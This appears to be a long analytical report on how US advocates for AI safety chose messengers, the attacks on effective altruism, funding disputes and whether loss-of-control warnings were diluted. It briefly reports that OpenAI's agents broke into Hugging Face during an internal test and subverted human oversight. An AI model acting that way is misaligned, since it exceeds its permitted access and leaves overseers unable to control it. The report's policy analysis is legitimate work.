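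| Democratic leaders | Environment | Belief that human-caused climate change is a hoax rose 0.60 points out of 7 |
| Climate scientists | Environment | Belief in a scientific consensus rose 0.54 points out of 7 |

The table offers only weak statistical evidence for sending generals and Republicans. The researchers used a lenient test that would label about a fifth of comparisons significant even if no speaker had any effect. They found 14 significant results in 56 comparisons among Republicans, when chance alone would produce about 11. Judging by their published estimates and margins of error, only two of the 56 clearly pass the stricter test that most studies use, about as many as chance would produce.

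The military leaders had no clear effect on Republicans' support for laws to promote renewable energy, whichever subject they talked about. The study gives organisers some reason to think a general could make the danger more believable, but not that one would increase support for a bill.

Bolsen and colleagues conclude that scientists had little effect or a negative one. Across the whole sample, people who read the scientists' appeal about national security became less convinced that climate change was happening. However, Republicans who read the scientists' appeal about the environment became more likely to believe in a consensus. One possible explanation is that people trust scientists less when they speak outside their own subject. If so, Hinton would be more convincing on how neural networks learn than on how soon Congress must act.

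Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale tested speakers like these outside the laboratory in a study published in 2021. According to The Journalist's Resource, they chose two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta, and randomly selected postcodes to receive online video advertisements for a month in the summer of 2019. The speakers were Inglis, the retired Air Force general Ron Keys, the evangelical academic Katharine Hayhoe, and Jerry Taylor, the Republican head of a centrist think tank. Keys talked about military bases threatened by rising seas. People in the selected postcodes received an average of about seven videos each.

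The researchers then surveyed 1,600 people, half of them from areas without the advertisements. Among the 540 Republicans, the answers differed as follows:

| Belief about global warming | Saw the videos | Did not see them |
|---|---|---|
| It is real | 40% | 33% |
| Humans cause it | 29% | 19% |
| It will harm future generations | 41% | 25% |

With so few Republicans, the 7-point gap in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the 16-point gap in the last row is much harder to explain by chance. Grist also reports that worry about global warming rose 13 points among Republicans who saw the videos.

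This is the most realistic of the climate experiments, because people saw the videos among everything else on their screens. But it compared the videos with no videos, so it doesn't show that the speakers caused the effect. An unknown narrator reading the same facts might have done as well. The researchers also picked districts where they expected people to be persuadable, and they didn't measure how long the effect lasted.

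Other research is less encouraging. *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021) describes an experiment on Covid-19, climate change and vaccines. Corrections that cited a scientific consensus were never more effective than ordinary ones, and, judging by the title, partisan messages had limited effects too. Results from climate change research therefore may not carry over to other subjects.

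### What happens when people discover a front group

Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, studied groups that companies fund under misleading names, using three real examples: the National Wetlands Coalition, Citizens for Better Medicare and Keep America Beautiful. Each name suggested public spirit, but each group opposed government action on the problem its name referred to. The researchers named one corporate sponsor for each, such as Exxon-Mobil for the wetlands group.

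The experiment took four weeks and involved 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest. In the first week, the researchers measured the students' opinions and assigned each of them to an issue on which they favoured government action. In the third, students read a press release from the front group. In the fourth, they read a news story that revealed who paid for it. The students gave these average scores out of 7:

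| | Before the campaign | After the press release | After the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the corporate sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The press release moved opinion slightly in the sponsor's favour, and after the exposure opinion returned almost to where it had started. This resembles the listener in the example, whose estimate falls from 31% to about 10.5% and no further. But the group and its sponsor both ended up with less credibility than they started with. For an organisation that expects to lobby for years, losing credibility may be worse than losing a single argument.

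The study can't show how much of the recovery in opinion was due to the exposure, because every student read the news story and there was no comparison group to show whether opinions would have recovered without it. The press release may also have had less effect than it seems. The researchers picked an issue that each student already viewed favourably, and people chosen for high scores tend to score a little lower the next time.

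Groups that warn about AI also differ from these companies. A wetlands coalition that opposes protecting wetlands is deceiving people about its purpose, while Humans First was open about its purpose but not about its founders. Voters who learned about its origins might be less angry than the students were, or they might react just as badly because they dislike the founders more. The study suggests that disclosing a tie at the start is safer, although it did not test a group that did so.

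Pfau and colleagues also tried warning people in advance. In the second week, 116 of the students read a message headed "Beware of Groups that Seek to Mislead", which the researchers attributed to a group they had made up. It described front groups in general without mentioning the one the students would encounter. The other 88 read an unrelated article about swearing in politics. After the press release, support for government action averaged 5.45 among the warned students and 5.13 among the rest. The warned students had started out slightly more supportive, so the benefit of the warning was smaller than that gap, and the researchers call the effects modest.

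David Sacks's attacks on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" could have the same effect as this general warning. An official who has heard for a year that effective altruists hide behind other people may be suspicious of the next pastor or general who talks about AI, even one with no ties to effective altruists. The experiment doesn't show that this happened, but it gives outside messengers a reason to worry about how other groups behave.

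### Experiments on AI

Few experiments from 2024 to 2026 seem to vary the speaker or party behind a warning about AI. The closest evidence on catastrophic risks is Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). In a first round, Engagious told people to take these risks seriously because the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

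A company head's warning about his own product should be good evidence because it might hurt his business, unless the listener thinks it is advertising. We can't tell from the result whether conservatives rejected the speakers or the argument, so we can't conclude that they would have believed a general or a pastor.

Engagious also found that people supported all six policies it tested, including a kill switch for a crisis and stronger export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is right, advocates may not need a persuasive messenger to win public support for a kill switch, although they might need one to make people care enough to press Congress about it.

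Other experiments change the message instead of the speaker. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships and mental health rather than extinction. Speakers like Hawley and Amy Kremer talk about children and workers much more than most AI researchers do, so if they reach more people, the reason could be their choice of subject rather than who they are.

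In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), researchers gave people briefing packets that described AI systems either as if they were human or in plainer terms. Another group read "Doomsday" articles about severe risks to society. The study can show whether alarming articles change people's views, but not whether it matters who wrote them. In a 2025 survey of 2,142 Americans, researchers did compare a scientist with a journalist as the speaker, but the subject was AI's effect on the environment.

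A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write one paragraph about losing control of AI and attribute it at random to a retired general, a pastor, a Republican senator or an AI safety researcher. They could then tell half the readers that an effective altruist donor had paid for the speaker's work, and ask all the readers for their views on the danger and a particular bill.

### Why Congress may respond differently

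None of these experiments tested members of Congress or their staff, the people outside messengers most need to persuade in Washington. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that Republican officials supported regulating AI less than Democratic ones did. So party matters to people in government as well as to voters, but the surveys didn't vary who made the case for regulation.

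Congressional staff can look up a witness's employer and donors before a meeting, and opponents will often do it for them. Senate staff may therefore know about a tie that would stay hidden from most voters. But staff deal with funded advocates every day, so they may be less shocked than a student would be to learn that someone is funding a witness.

Belief in a warning also does not determine how a legislator votes. A legislator who believes it may still vote against a bill because party leaders oppose it, or for fear of losing their seat as Inglis did. Another may not believe the warning but vote for the bill because it is popular at home. An experiment that measures only belief would record the second legislator as a failure, even though that legislator's vote helped to pass the law and the first one's did not.

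Most participants also read a speaker's message without seeing an immediate reply. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that their method made students pay closer attention to the messages than people normally would. In Congress, opponents answer with their own experts, and the argument goes on for years.

Climate change differs from AI in two more ways that affect the comparison. More than 97% of climate scientists agree that the planet is warming, in large part because of human activity, but Hinton and Bengio still disagree with Yann LeCun about the risk of losing control of AI. A Republican who warns of that risk is therefore taking a side in a dispute, whereas one who accepts the climate consensus is vouching for settled science. The two parties' voters are also much closer together on AI than on climate change, so a Republican who warns about AI is less surprising than one who accepts climate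 science, and each new one makes the next less so.

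## Whether outside messengers made the label less costly

In the eight cases, opponents rarely called the outside messengers effective altruists. They used the label much more often against the people who had organised or paid for the message. Few officials who had avoided the subject demonstrably engaged with it because of a new speaker.

| Case | Speakers' ties | Organisers' ties | Did opponents use the label? | Did officials who had kept away engage? |
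|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio, 2023 | No personal ties; Bengio's nonprofit later took EA money | CAIS had EA funding; a Senate subcommittee held the hearing | Not at the hearing | No clear case |
| Former defence officials | Carson's group takes EA money; a forum post invited effective altruists to fund Beall's | The same groups | Occasionally | Possibly Nathaniel Moran |
| October 2025 statement | Mostly none | FLI had received EA grants | Critics mainly attacked the proposal | No sitting member of Congress clearly signed |
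| Populist Republicans | None evident | None evident | Apparently not against Hawley | Few Republicans joined him |
| Humans First | Kremer had none before she joined | CAIS staff founded it, and CAIS lent it money | Yes, repeatedly | Some lawmakers met Kremer, perhaps about data centres |
| May 2026 letter | Mostly none | Humans First | Yes, about the order on testing | No clear case |
| Pope and clergy | None evident for Leo; some pastors had links to FLI | FLI hosts the evangelical letter | Not in the main replies to Leo | No clear case |
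| Hinton's 2026 briefing | Hinton had none; Cotra had worked for Open Philanthropy | Sanders had none evident | Not in Trump's or Johnson's remarks | Kennedy came, but he already had a bill |

The last column may understate the outsiders' influence, because an official who accepts a meeting because of a general's signature has no reason to say so publicly. Moran is the official most likely to have been persuaded by an outsider, since he agreed with Mark Beall about the danger a year before he co-sponsored the kill switch bill. But he introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which is a simpler explanation for the timing.

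Some officials engaged with AI risk without any outside messenger. Zvi credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with convincing Representative Greg Casar, who later backed Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Transformer's *Why the executive order debacle matters* describes a White House faction that was taking the risks of frontier models seriously by May 2026 and probably included Susie Wiles and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Anthropic's Mythos model and hostile public opinion seem to have worried this faction more than any letter did.

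### Speakers who were hard to label

On one reading of the table, the label lost force because nobody could plausibly apply it to a pope or a Nobel laureate. The Pope fits this reading best, since even David Sacks, who had complained of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", apparently didn't use the label in his reply to the encyclical. Hinton fits too, since Trump and Johnson rejected regulation in September 2026 without accusing him of anything.

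Hawley also escaped the label. Leicht argues that Sacks and his allies could safely attack effective altruists because no Republican politicians were among them. If they had dismissed worries about jobs and children's mental health in the same tone, powerful Republicans would have begun to scrutinise their influence over the president. On this account, Hawley's Senate seat protected him more than his lack of effective altruist donors did. A retired Republican general with no voters behind him might be less protected.

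Being hard to label helps a speaker only modestly, because opponents can ignore someone they can't discredit. In September, Trump said that the people behind warnings about AI were the same people who had warned about climate change. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes him promising that Americans would soon learn whom these people were "working for". He named no one, so he didn't have to explain why the accusation would apply to Hinton or the Pope.

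Officials also kept using the label despite the new messengers. The Pentagon pledged that the United States would "NEVER" be an effective altruist country, and its head, Pete Hegseth, called the philosophy "defective altruism". *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that a White House memo called effective altruism globalist and sectarian, and that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the military contractor Palantir, compared it to Marxism. The New York Post called it a "wacky cult", according to AFP.

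Most of these attacks came after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Anthropic had taken Dustin Moskovitz's money, so opponents had an easier target than Hinton. An Economist editorial, which Hindustan Times also ran under the title *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, complained that critics find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball". Sending a laureate to the Capitol doesn't stop these critics while many people with effective altruist ties are still speaking.

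### Following the money

A second reading is that opponents applied the label to the organiser and the funder instead of the speaker. The Humans First case fits this reading best. Jordan Schachtel, who led the attack, focused on who had incorporated Amy Kremer's group and said little about whether she believed in effective altruism. The May 2026 letter also fits. On the day it came out, the Washington Examiner asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of a movement that effective altruists had launched.

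Schachtel's newsletter, The Dossier, treated the clergy in the same way. *The Missionaries of AI Doom* describes a Future of Life Institute (FLI) programme that offers religious organisations grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for projects on the race to build advanced AI. It adds that FLI's representatives distributed the 2025 evangelical letter to journalists, and that days later FLI sponsored a conference where Max Tegmark shared a panel with Johnnie Moore, one of the letter's two leaders. If FLI's representatives did distribute the letter, FLI was helping with it from the start, though that wouldn't show that FLI wrote it or changed what the pastors thought.

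Some of the newsletter's other evidence is poor. It accuses Gerrit W. Gong, a Latter-day Saint leader, of treating effective altruism as the height of morality. In the quoted passage, Gong says that "we still need effective altruism" along with care and caution. He may have meant the movement or just altruism that works.

After Coxon resigned, right-wing users of X began tracing grants. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* describes how the users started with his warning and soon reached METR, the nonprofit that had investigated OpenAI's agents. The Stanford Review then pointed out that Anthropic was the second-largest contributor to Ted Lieu, who wrote the kill switch bill with Moran, and the largest contributor to Jay Obernolte, who introduced a broader bill. Others alleged foreign influence. In May, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign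 Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) blamed Chinese state media and money from foreign billionaires, among others.

The criticism only partly moved to funding, because opponents had always attacked the funding. In 2023, before most of the outside messengers had spoken, Brendan Bordelon was already writing about who paid congressional fellows. Opponents could still attack the funding after the speaker changed. The change could even make matters worse, because a pastor with an undisclosed sponsor is a better news story than an effective altruist who works for an effective altruist group.

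### The Bull Moose Project's $43 billion

The largest number in these attacks comes from the Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group. It published *The $43 Billion Machine* in late April 2026, according to its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026). The report's summary says that a small network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic has already "deployed" $5.9 billion and publicly promised another $37.8 billion. So about 86% of the money in the title has not been spent. Much of it depends on Anthropic's seven co-founders selling shares and keeping their pledges to give away 80%.

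The $5.9 billion needs just as much care:

- Coefficient Giving's grants account for $3.9 billion, about two thirds.
- Political giving accounts for more than $611 million. If all of it is in the total, that is about a tenth.
- Roughly $1.4 billion would then remain for everything else.

Coefficient funds much more than AI work. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts its giving since 2011 at $7 billion and calls it a major force in global public health and animal welfare. The $3.9 billion figure is more than half of that total, so it almost certainly includes a lot of health and animal grants. Coefficient expects to give $2 billion in 2026, and The Next Web reports that about half will go to health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, an increase that Coefficient calls a one-off. A total that combines health grants with AI advocacy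 is a very poor measure of how much anyone has spent to influence Washington.

The group's president, Buzzetti, described the money even more loosely. He wrote in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence* that effective altruist groups had spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". That conflicts with his own group's summary, which shows that some of the money went to health grants.

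The claim that 99.8% went to Democrats also differs across three texts, though one version may be right. In the summary, the figure is a share of the $611 million. In Buzzetti's press release, it is a share of donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The New York Post said the $611 million went to candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations such as FLI, and applied the percentage only to the candidates.

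The $611 million total also depends on who counts as an effective altruist. Moskovitz gave $135 million of it, or 22%. The summary names LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as other members of the "funder class". The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, which is hostile to the movement, says only that Hoffman has described his giving in similar terms. Including rich Democrats with loose ties to the movement makes the total larger and more Democratic.

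Still, a Republican could reasonably care that, according to the summary, every dollar of Moskovitz's own political donations went to Democrats. This helps explain why conservatives are wary of groups he has funded, though it doesn't make a warning about AI false.

The group's claim about Republican lobbyists hired "to provide them cover" referred to roughly half a dozen people and firms. Some hiring of this kind certainly happened. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that Anthropic employs a former senior Republican staff member and a Democratic former Justice Department lawyer, and pays firms aligned with each party. But companies that want votes from both parties commonly do this, and it doesn't show that anyone was hiding. It also has little to do with outside messengers, since everyone in Congress knows a lobbyist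 speaks for a client.

Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blogger's response to the Post's article, calls the coverage deceptive and compares it to a board covered in red string. The blogger points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute. Trump's former chief of staff oversees the institute, and Trump gave it $1 million. The Post also quoted Nathan Leamer, the head of the industry-friendly Build American AI, without disclosing who funded his group.

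Pixel Envy concludes that the Bull Moose Project takes OpenAI's side in a proxy war with Anthropic. The group's position may favor OpenAI, but the blogger doesn't show that any AI company paid for the report. The Bull Moose Project also supports tougher competition law for online platforms and a Texas law regulating app stores, so it would be an odd front for the technology industry. Its links to Trump's circle are a reason to check the report's figures, which don't hold up well regardless of who paid for them.

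### Using the proposals and avoiding the people

By October 2026, the label seemed to keep people out of the White House more than it kept out their proposals. World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化* relays a Washington Post report that Trump's allies had adopted some of the safety advocates' proposals while sidelining the advocates.

Outside oversight of AI companies is the main example. Companies had worked for years with nonprofits from the San Francisco Bay Area's AI safety community, which has deep roots in effective altruism. The White House Accord of 29 September committed six companies to hiring external auditors. Sacks said on his podcast that the auditors should be professionals, not "NGOs", and others close to Trump wanted the biggest American consulting firms to do the work. Sacks had already written that METR was too close to Anthropic to count as independent. Soon afterwards,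 Anthropic announced it would set up an external evaluation team with the consulting firm Accenture. The order of events suggests the criticism had an effect, though Anthropic may already have been planning the arrangement.

It is fair to question METR's independence, since an auditor shouldn't depend on the company it inspects. But a consulting firm paid by its client has a similar problem, and METR had recently helped establish how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Excluding an experienced group because of its social circle could leave the government with a respectable auditor that doesn't know what to look for.

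Congress behaved differently from the White House. Hawley called METR's Chris Painter as a witness on 30 September, the day after the accord, so a label that could do serious harm at the White House could matter little in a Senate hearing the same week. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the Post that Trump's allies were trying to smear anyone who pushed for meaningful regulation. He also claimed that his side was winning, because the public agreed with it and Congress was willing to legislate.

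Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is an awkward example for people who hoped that new messengers would solve the problem. In *The Flood*, Leicht had named him as a hawkish security official whom opponents of regulation would struggle to portray as an effective altruist. Nobody portrayed him as one, but in September he compared the case for extreme AI risks to the philosophy of a death cult, and Trump then put him and Sacks on his new Super Intelligence Force.

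### New speakers with new enemies

On a third reading, advocates exchanged one liability for others. Hinton's 2026 briefing fits this reading well, because Sanders hosted it and only one Republican senator came. The Pope fits too, because he has quarreled with Trump over Iran and migrants.

Humans First fits both the second and third readings, because some conservatives distrusted its links to CAIS and some progressives distrusted Kremer.

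The evidence that Steve Bannon repels Democrats is weaker. Susan Rice, who served in three Democratic administrations, signed the October 2025 statement that he signed, and unions and progressives later endorsed FLI's declaration alongside him. Democrats in Congress may have kept their distance because of him or because they had doubts about banning superintelligence. Political enemies may find it unusually easy to sign the same open letter, since they don't have to appear together or give anything up.

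Speakers on the left also have enemies among AI safety groups' possible allies. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* quotes Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accusing traditional safety groups of "coziness around AI development". He thought the groups were too close to the companies, while Sacks thought they wanted to strangle the industry, so a speaker who reassures Shakir will probably alarm Sacks.

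Taken together, the attacks fit the second reading best, and officials' choices about whom to meet fit the third. The first explains little beyond the cases of the Pope and Hinton. Officials did not have to overcome a suspicion of effective altruism before listening to either man, and party mattered more in both cases.

Leicht proposes having many separate organisations and funders, so that each kind of politician can hear the argument from someone they find acceptable. He thinks a tight cluster of groups modelled on effective altruism is an easy target for attack advertisements. That seems right, but his plan takes time and depends on donors supporting groups whose other politics they may dislike. The groups would also have to be independent. If one donor paid for the pastor's group, the general's group and the union's group, an opponent could still draw a diagram linking them all to that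 donor.

### Would disclosure help?

Groups could also make such diagrams less surprising by publishing their ties first. Experiments on front groups suggest that people punish a hidden sponsor when they discover it, though they didn't test early disclosure. The 2026 argument over Public First Action shows why some groups still prefer secrecy.

Carson co-founded Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports rules on AI and sends money to three super PACs. Unlike the super PACs, it does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs from undisclosed donors. The only donor the nonprofit had disclosed was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it influenced federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from someone else.

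By the end of June, the group had raised over $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reports that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million, so more than $60 million came from others. Keeping their names secret looks bad for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top issue. It also undercuts Carson as an outside messenger, because an official who trusts him as a former Army lawyer can't find out who else is paying for his campaign.

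Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He appears in public records because he gave $500,000 directly to one of the super PACs. He wanted to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC network backed by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Leading the Future names its donors, while Public First Action conceals some of its own. But Leading the Future's affiliate, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors, and Citation Needed argues that passing money through several organisations obscures where it started. Birnbaum (2026) also reports a Campaign Legal Center complaint alleging that two super PACs in the network hid whom they were paying by sending over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies.

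A group that discloses its funders when its opponents don't may just give them material for attacks. When reporters for Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* asked Leamer about his organisations' finances, he attacked Transformer's publicly listed funding from Open Philanthropy and didn't provide a list of his own donors. Coefficient's published grants also make it easy for critics to add up large totals.

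Disclosure is probably still worthwhile for groups that expect to lobby for years. Americans for Responsible Innovation disclosed its money from Coefficient, so opponents can criticise it for taking the money but can't claim to have uncovered it. Humans First left something undisclosed for its critics to find.

An official needs to know who recruited an outside messenger, who drafted the letter, and whether anyone paid the messenger or covered their costs. A list of donors would leave out much of this. For Hinton, these details would show that the organisers' money had little to do with him. For Kremer, they would include the size and terms of the loan from CAIS, which Humans First could still publish.

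## Whether the loss-of-control argument was diluted

Avoiding the effective altruist label helps advocates only if the new messengers still warn about losing control of AI. Pastors, parents and opponents of data centres have many other demands, and people in AI safety disagree about whether association with these groups strengthens or weakens the warning.

### Seven texts compared

The table covers the five main public texts, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's testing bill, and the Humans First website on data centres. In the third column, "two of eight" means that the text lists eight harms, two of which are extinction and loss of control.

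| Text | Extinction or loss of control? | Share of the listed harms | Would the demand reduce the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction only | One of one | Not by itself, because it contains no policy |
| Testing bill, September 2025 | Loss of control, first on the list | Two of seven, counting AI that deceives its operators | Partly, but a company could release the model whatever the tests found |
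| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Both | Two of eight | Yes, if anyone could enforce it |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Loss of control only | One of five headings | Yes, through the same prohibition, off-switches and limits on design |
| Letter to Trump, May 2026 | Neither, in the passages reporters quoted | None of nine | Possibly, if the examiners looked for it |
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | Only in Pope Leo's remark at the launch about weapons beyond human reach | Part of one of five main subjects | A slowdown would help, but sharing finished models could make control harder |
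| Humans First website on data centres, 2026 | Existential risk | One of seven, in last place | Only if nearly every community refused |

These counts are rough. The October 2025 signatories listed six other harms but built their whole demand around superintelligence.

The share of listed harms that involve loss of control is also a poor guide to what policy people want. The people who warned only of extinction in 2023 asked for no particular policy. Trump's supporters apparently mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control in May 2026, yet they wanted the government to be able to refuse to allow a release.

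The share tends to fall over time, but that alone doesn't show that the argument was diluted. Pope Leo started from Catholic teaching on labour, and Kentucky residents from concern about their water supply. Neither had adopted the loss-of-control argument, so they could not have diluted it.

Following the same organiser over time is more revealing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ended its list of dangers with human extinction. Five months later its coalition dropped the word "extinction" but kept the ban on superintelligence and added rules that a regulator could apply. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) issued a statement in 2023 that was only about extinction. Three years later Humans First, which CAIS staff had founded, listed existential risk last among seven dangers. Amy Kremer was running the group by then, so CAIS may not have chosen the order.

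Hawley, by contrast, moved toward the loss-of-control argument in his speeches and letters. In September 2025 he warned about an elite that wanted to replace workers, and a year later he accused OpenAI's agents of subverting human oversight.

### Leicht's case against a broad movement

Leicht predicted much of this in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, four months before CAIS staff incorporated Humans First. He thinks arguments about loss of control are too complicated to attract a mass following by themselves, so organisers would have to recruit people worried about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies in general.

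Leicht expects those recruits to take over. He argues that members join a movement for a vague idea and a specific demand, and judge success by the demand. If the leaders change it, members feel betrayed and start fighting each other. But useful demands on AI safety have to change as the technology does. As examples, he gives a pause at the level of GPT-4 and special rules for models trained with about 10²⁵ operations, both of which he thought were already unworkable. Hawley's bill sets its threshold only ten times higher than that.

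Road safety campaigners can change their demands more easily because anyone can count road deaths. If seat belts don't reduce deaths enough, campaigners can move on to car design or speed limits without seeming to give up. Nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling, so leaders of an AI safety movement would struggle to show members why a new demand was better than the old one.

Some apparent victories might make things worse. Leicht gives the example of companies that stop releasing advanced models but keep using them internally. Ten months after he wrote this, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. If a movement had campaigned only against public releases, its demands would not have covered the break-in.

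Leicht also thinks vague public support lets legislators pass a law on an unrelated AI problem and tell voters that they have regulated AI. Advocates can't credibly threaten to punish legislators for choosing the wrong law if most of the movement is happy with it.

He also worries about experts, because most people know little about AI safety and a movement's worst moments could decide what they think of everyone in the field. He accepts research showing that radical activists can help moderates only if the public sees the two as separate. Groups that share donors would find it hard to prove that they are separate.

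The experience of John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, supports Leicht on this point. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, CAIS hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

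A narrow movement can have this problem too. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane and others in the industry blamed incendiary language from "doomers". A Substack account bearing the suspect's name had discussed Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If that book influenced him, he was responding to the undiluted extinction argument, not to a coalition's complaints about jobs.

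Leicht correctly predicted that opponents would use organisers' involvement to discredit popular support. He had credited the Senate's 99 to 1 vote for state AI laws to opposition that looked spontaneous, and warned that planned campaigns would make the next wave of opposition look fake. The Dossier made almost exactly that accusation against Humans First the following year.

He still wants some advocates to raise everyday concerns, and recommends small groups that each represent one constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Artists could campaign on copyright and unions on work. These groups would not dilute the loss-of-control argument because they would not be making it. But someone else would still have to persuade Congress to act on loss of control, and might have no organised voters to call on.

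### The case for starting with present harms

Alexander McCoy, who was leading the left wing of Humans First when Transformer interviewed him, thinks advocates shouldn't wait for a purer movement. He argues that Congress will pass AI legislation whether or not they take part, and that the constituencies that organise will decide what it contains. If AI safety researchers avoid politics, he says, their concerns "will be left out".

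Turnout at protests supports him. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 to demand an end to the AI race. Four months later people held 142 protests against data centres in 42 states. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that towns have had to move meetings about data centres outdoors to fit everyone in.

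McCoy calls jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centres "symptoms" of a disease, which he describes as a group of unaccountable billionaires gathering enormous power. He says researchers who fear extinction are trying to treat the same disease from another angle.

He is partly right, since unaccountable companies can take risks that the public would refuse. But taking power away from technology billionaires wouldn't be enough to prevent a loss of control. A publicly owned laboratory with well-meaning staff could still train a system that resists correction if nobody knows how to check its goals.

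Sherman agrees with McCoy about tactics, although his own main concern is extinction. He knew nothing about AI until 2023, when he read an article by Yudkowsky predicting that everyone would die. Sherman thinks advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer illustrates this with an imaginary Ohio family. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the school, and a daughter wants to leave college for construction work. Sherman would talk to each of them about the problem they already have, and he wants ordinary people to do the same in their own communities.

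The plan depends on whether people who join over one of those problems go on to support measures against loss of control. Hawley is the best example of someone who did. He came to AI through his hostility to technology companies, and he introduced the testing bill well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Hank Green, a popular science presenter, went only partway. He made a paid video with ControlAI, a British group that campaigns on extinction risk, but then told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone was "silly".

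Organisers' own programmes can also let messengers avoid the loss-of-control argument. The Frame Fellowship, which supports people who make online videos, asked its fellows to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. Videos about automation at work counted towards the 60%, as did videos about catastrophe, so a fellow could meet the requirement without mentioning loss of control.

### Soares and the case for saying it outright

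Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks advocates hide the main claim far too often. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written shortly before his book came out, he argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who mentions extinction with embarrassment teaches them to find it embarrassing.

Soares describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really feared. The boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start wiping people out in as little as three years.

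Soares's main example of a diluted message is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and ask for rules with real force. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance discussed regulation in terms of competing with China or protecting big companies from smaller rivals. Soares thinks the bill's modest demand caused some of this misunderstanding, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than an annual report.

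One of the drafters concluded the opposite, that a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares concedes that the episode fits both explanations. A bill that asked for more could have made the extinction claim more believable but lost by a wider margin.

His other evidence comes from requests to endorse the book. He recalls asking about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But he chose whom to ask, and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would do so in public. The officials' silence may therefore have reflected the risk of speaking publicly more than their beliefs.

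Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, writes that most politicians have never heard about extinction risk or what preventing it would take. Alfour designed ControlAI's campaign to tell them directly, and thinks other groups worry too much about respectability. The Effective Altruism Forum post on extinction risk recommends that campaigners open with a different topic when they talk to the public, but it credits ControlAI's three-person team with persuading over a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Telling politicians about extinction risk directly may work better than telling voters, because politicians can hear the whole argument in a meeting.

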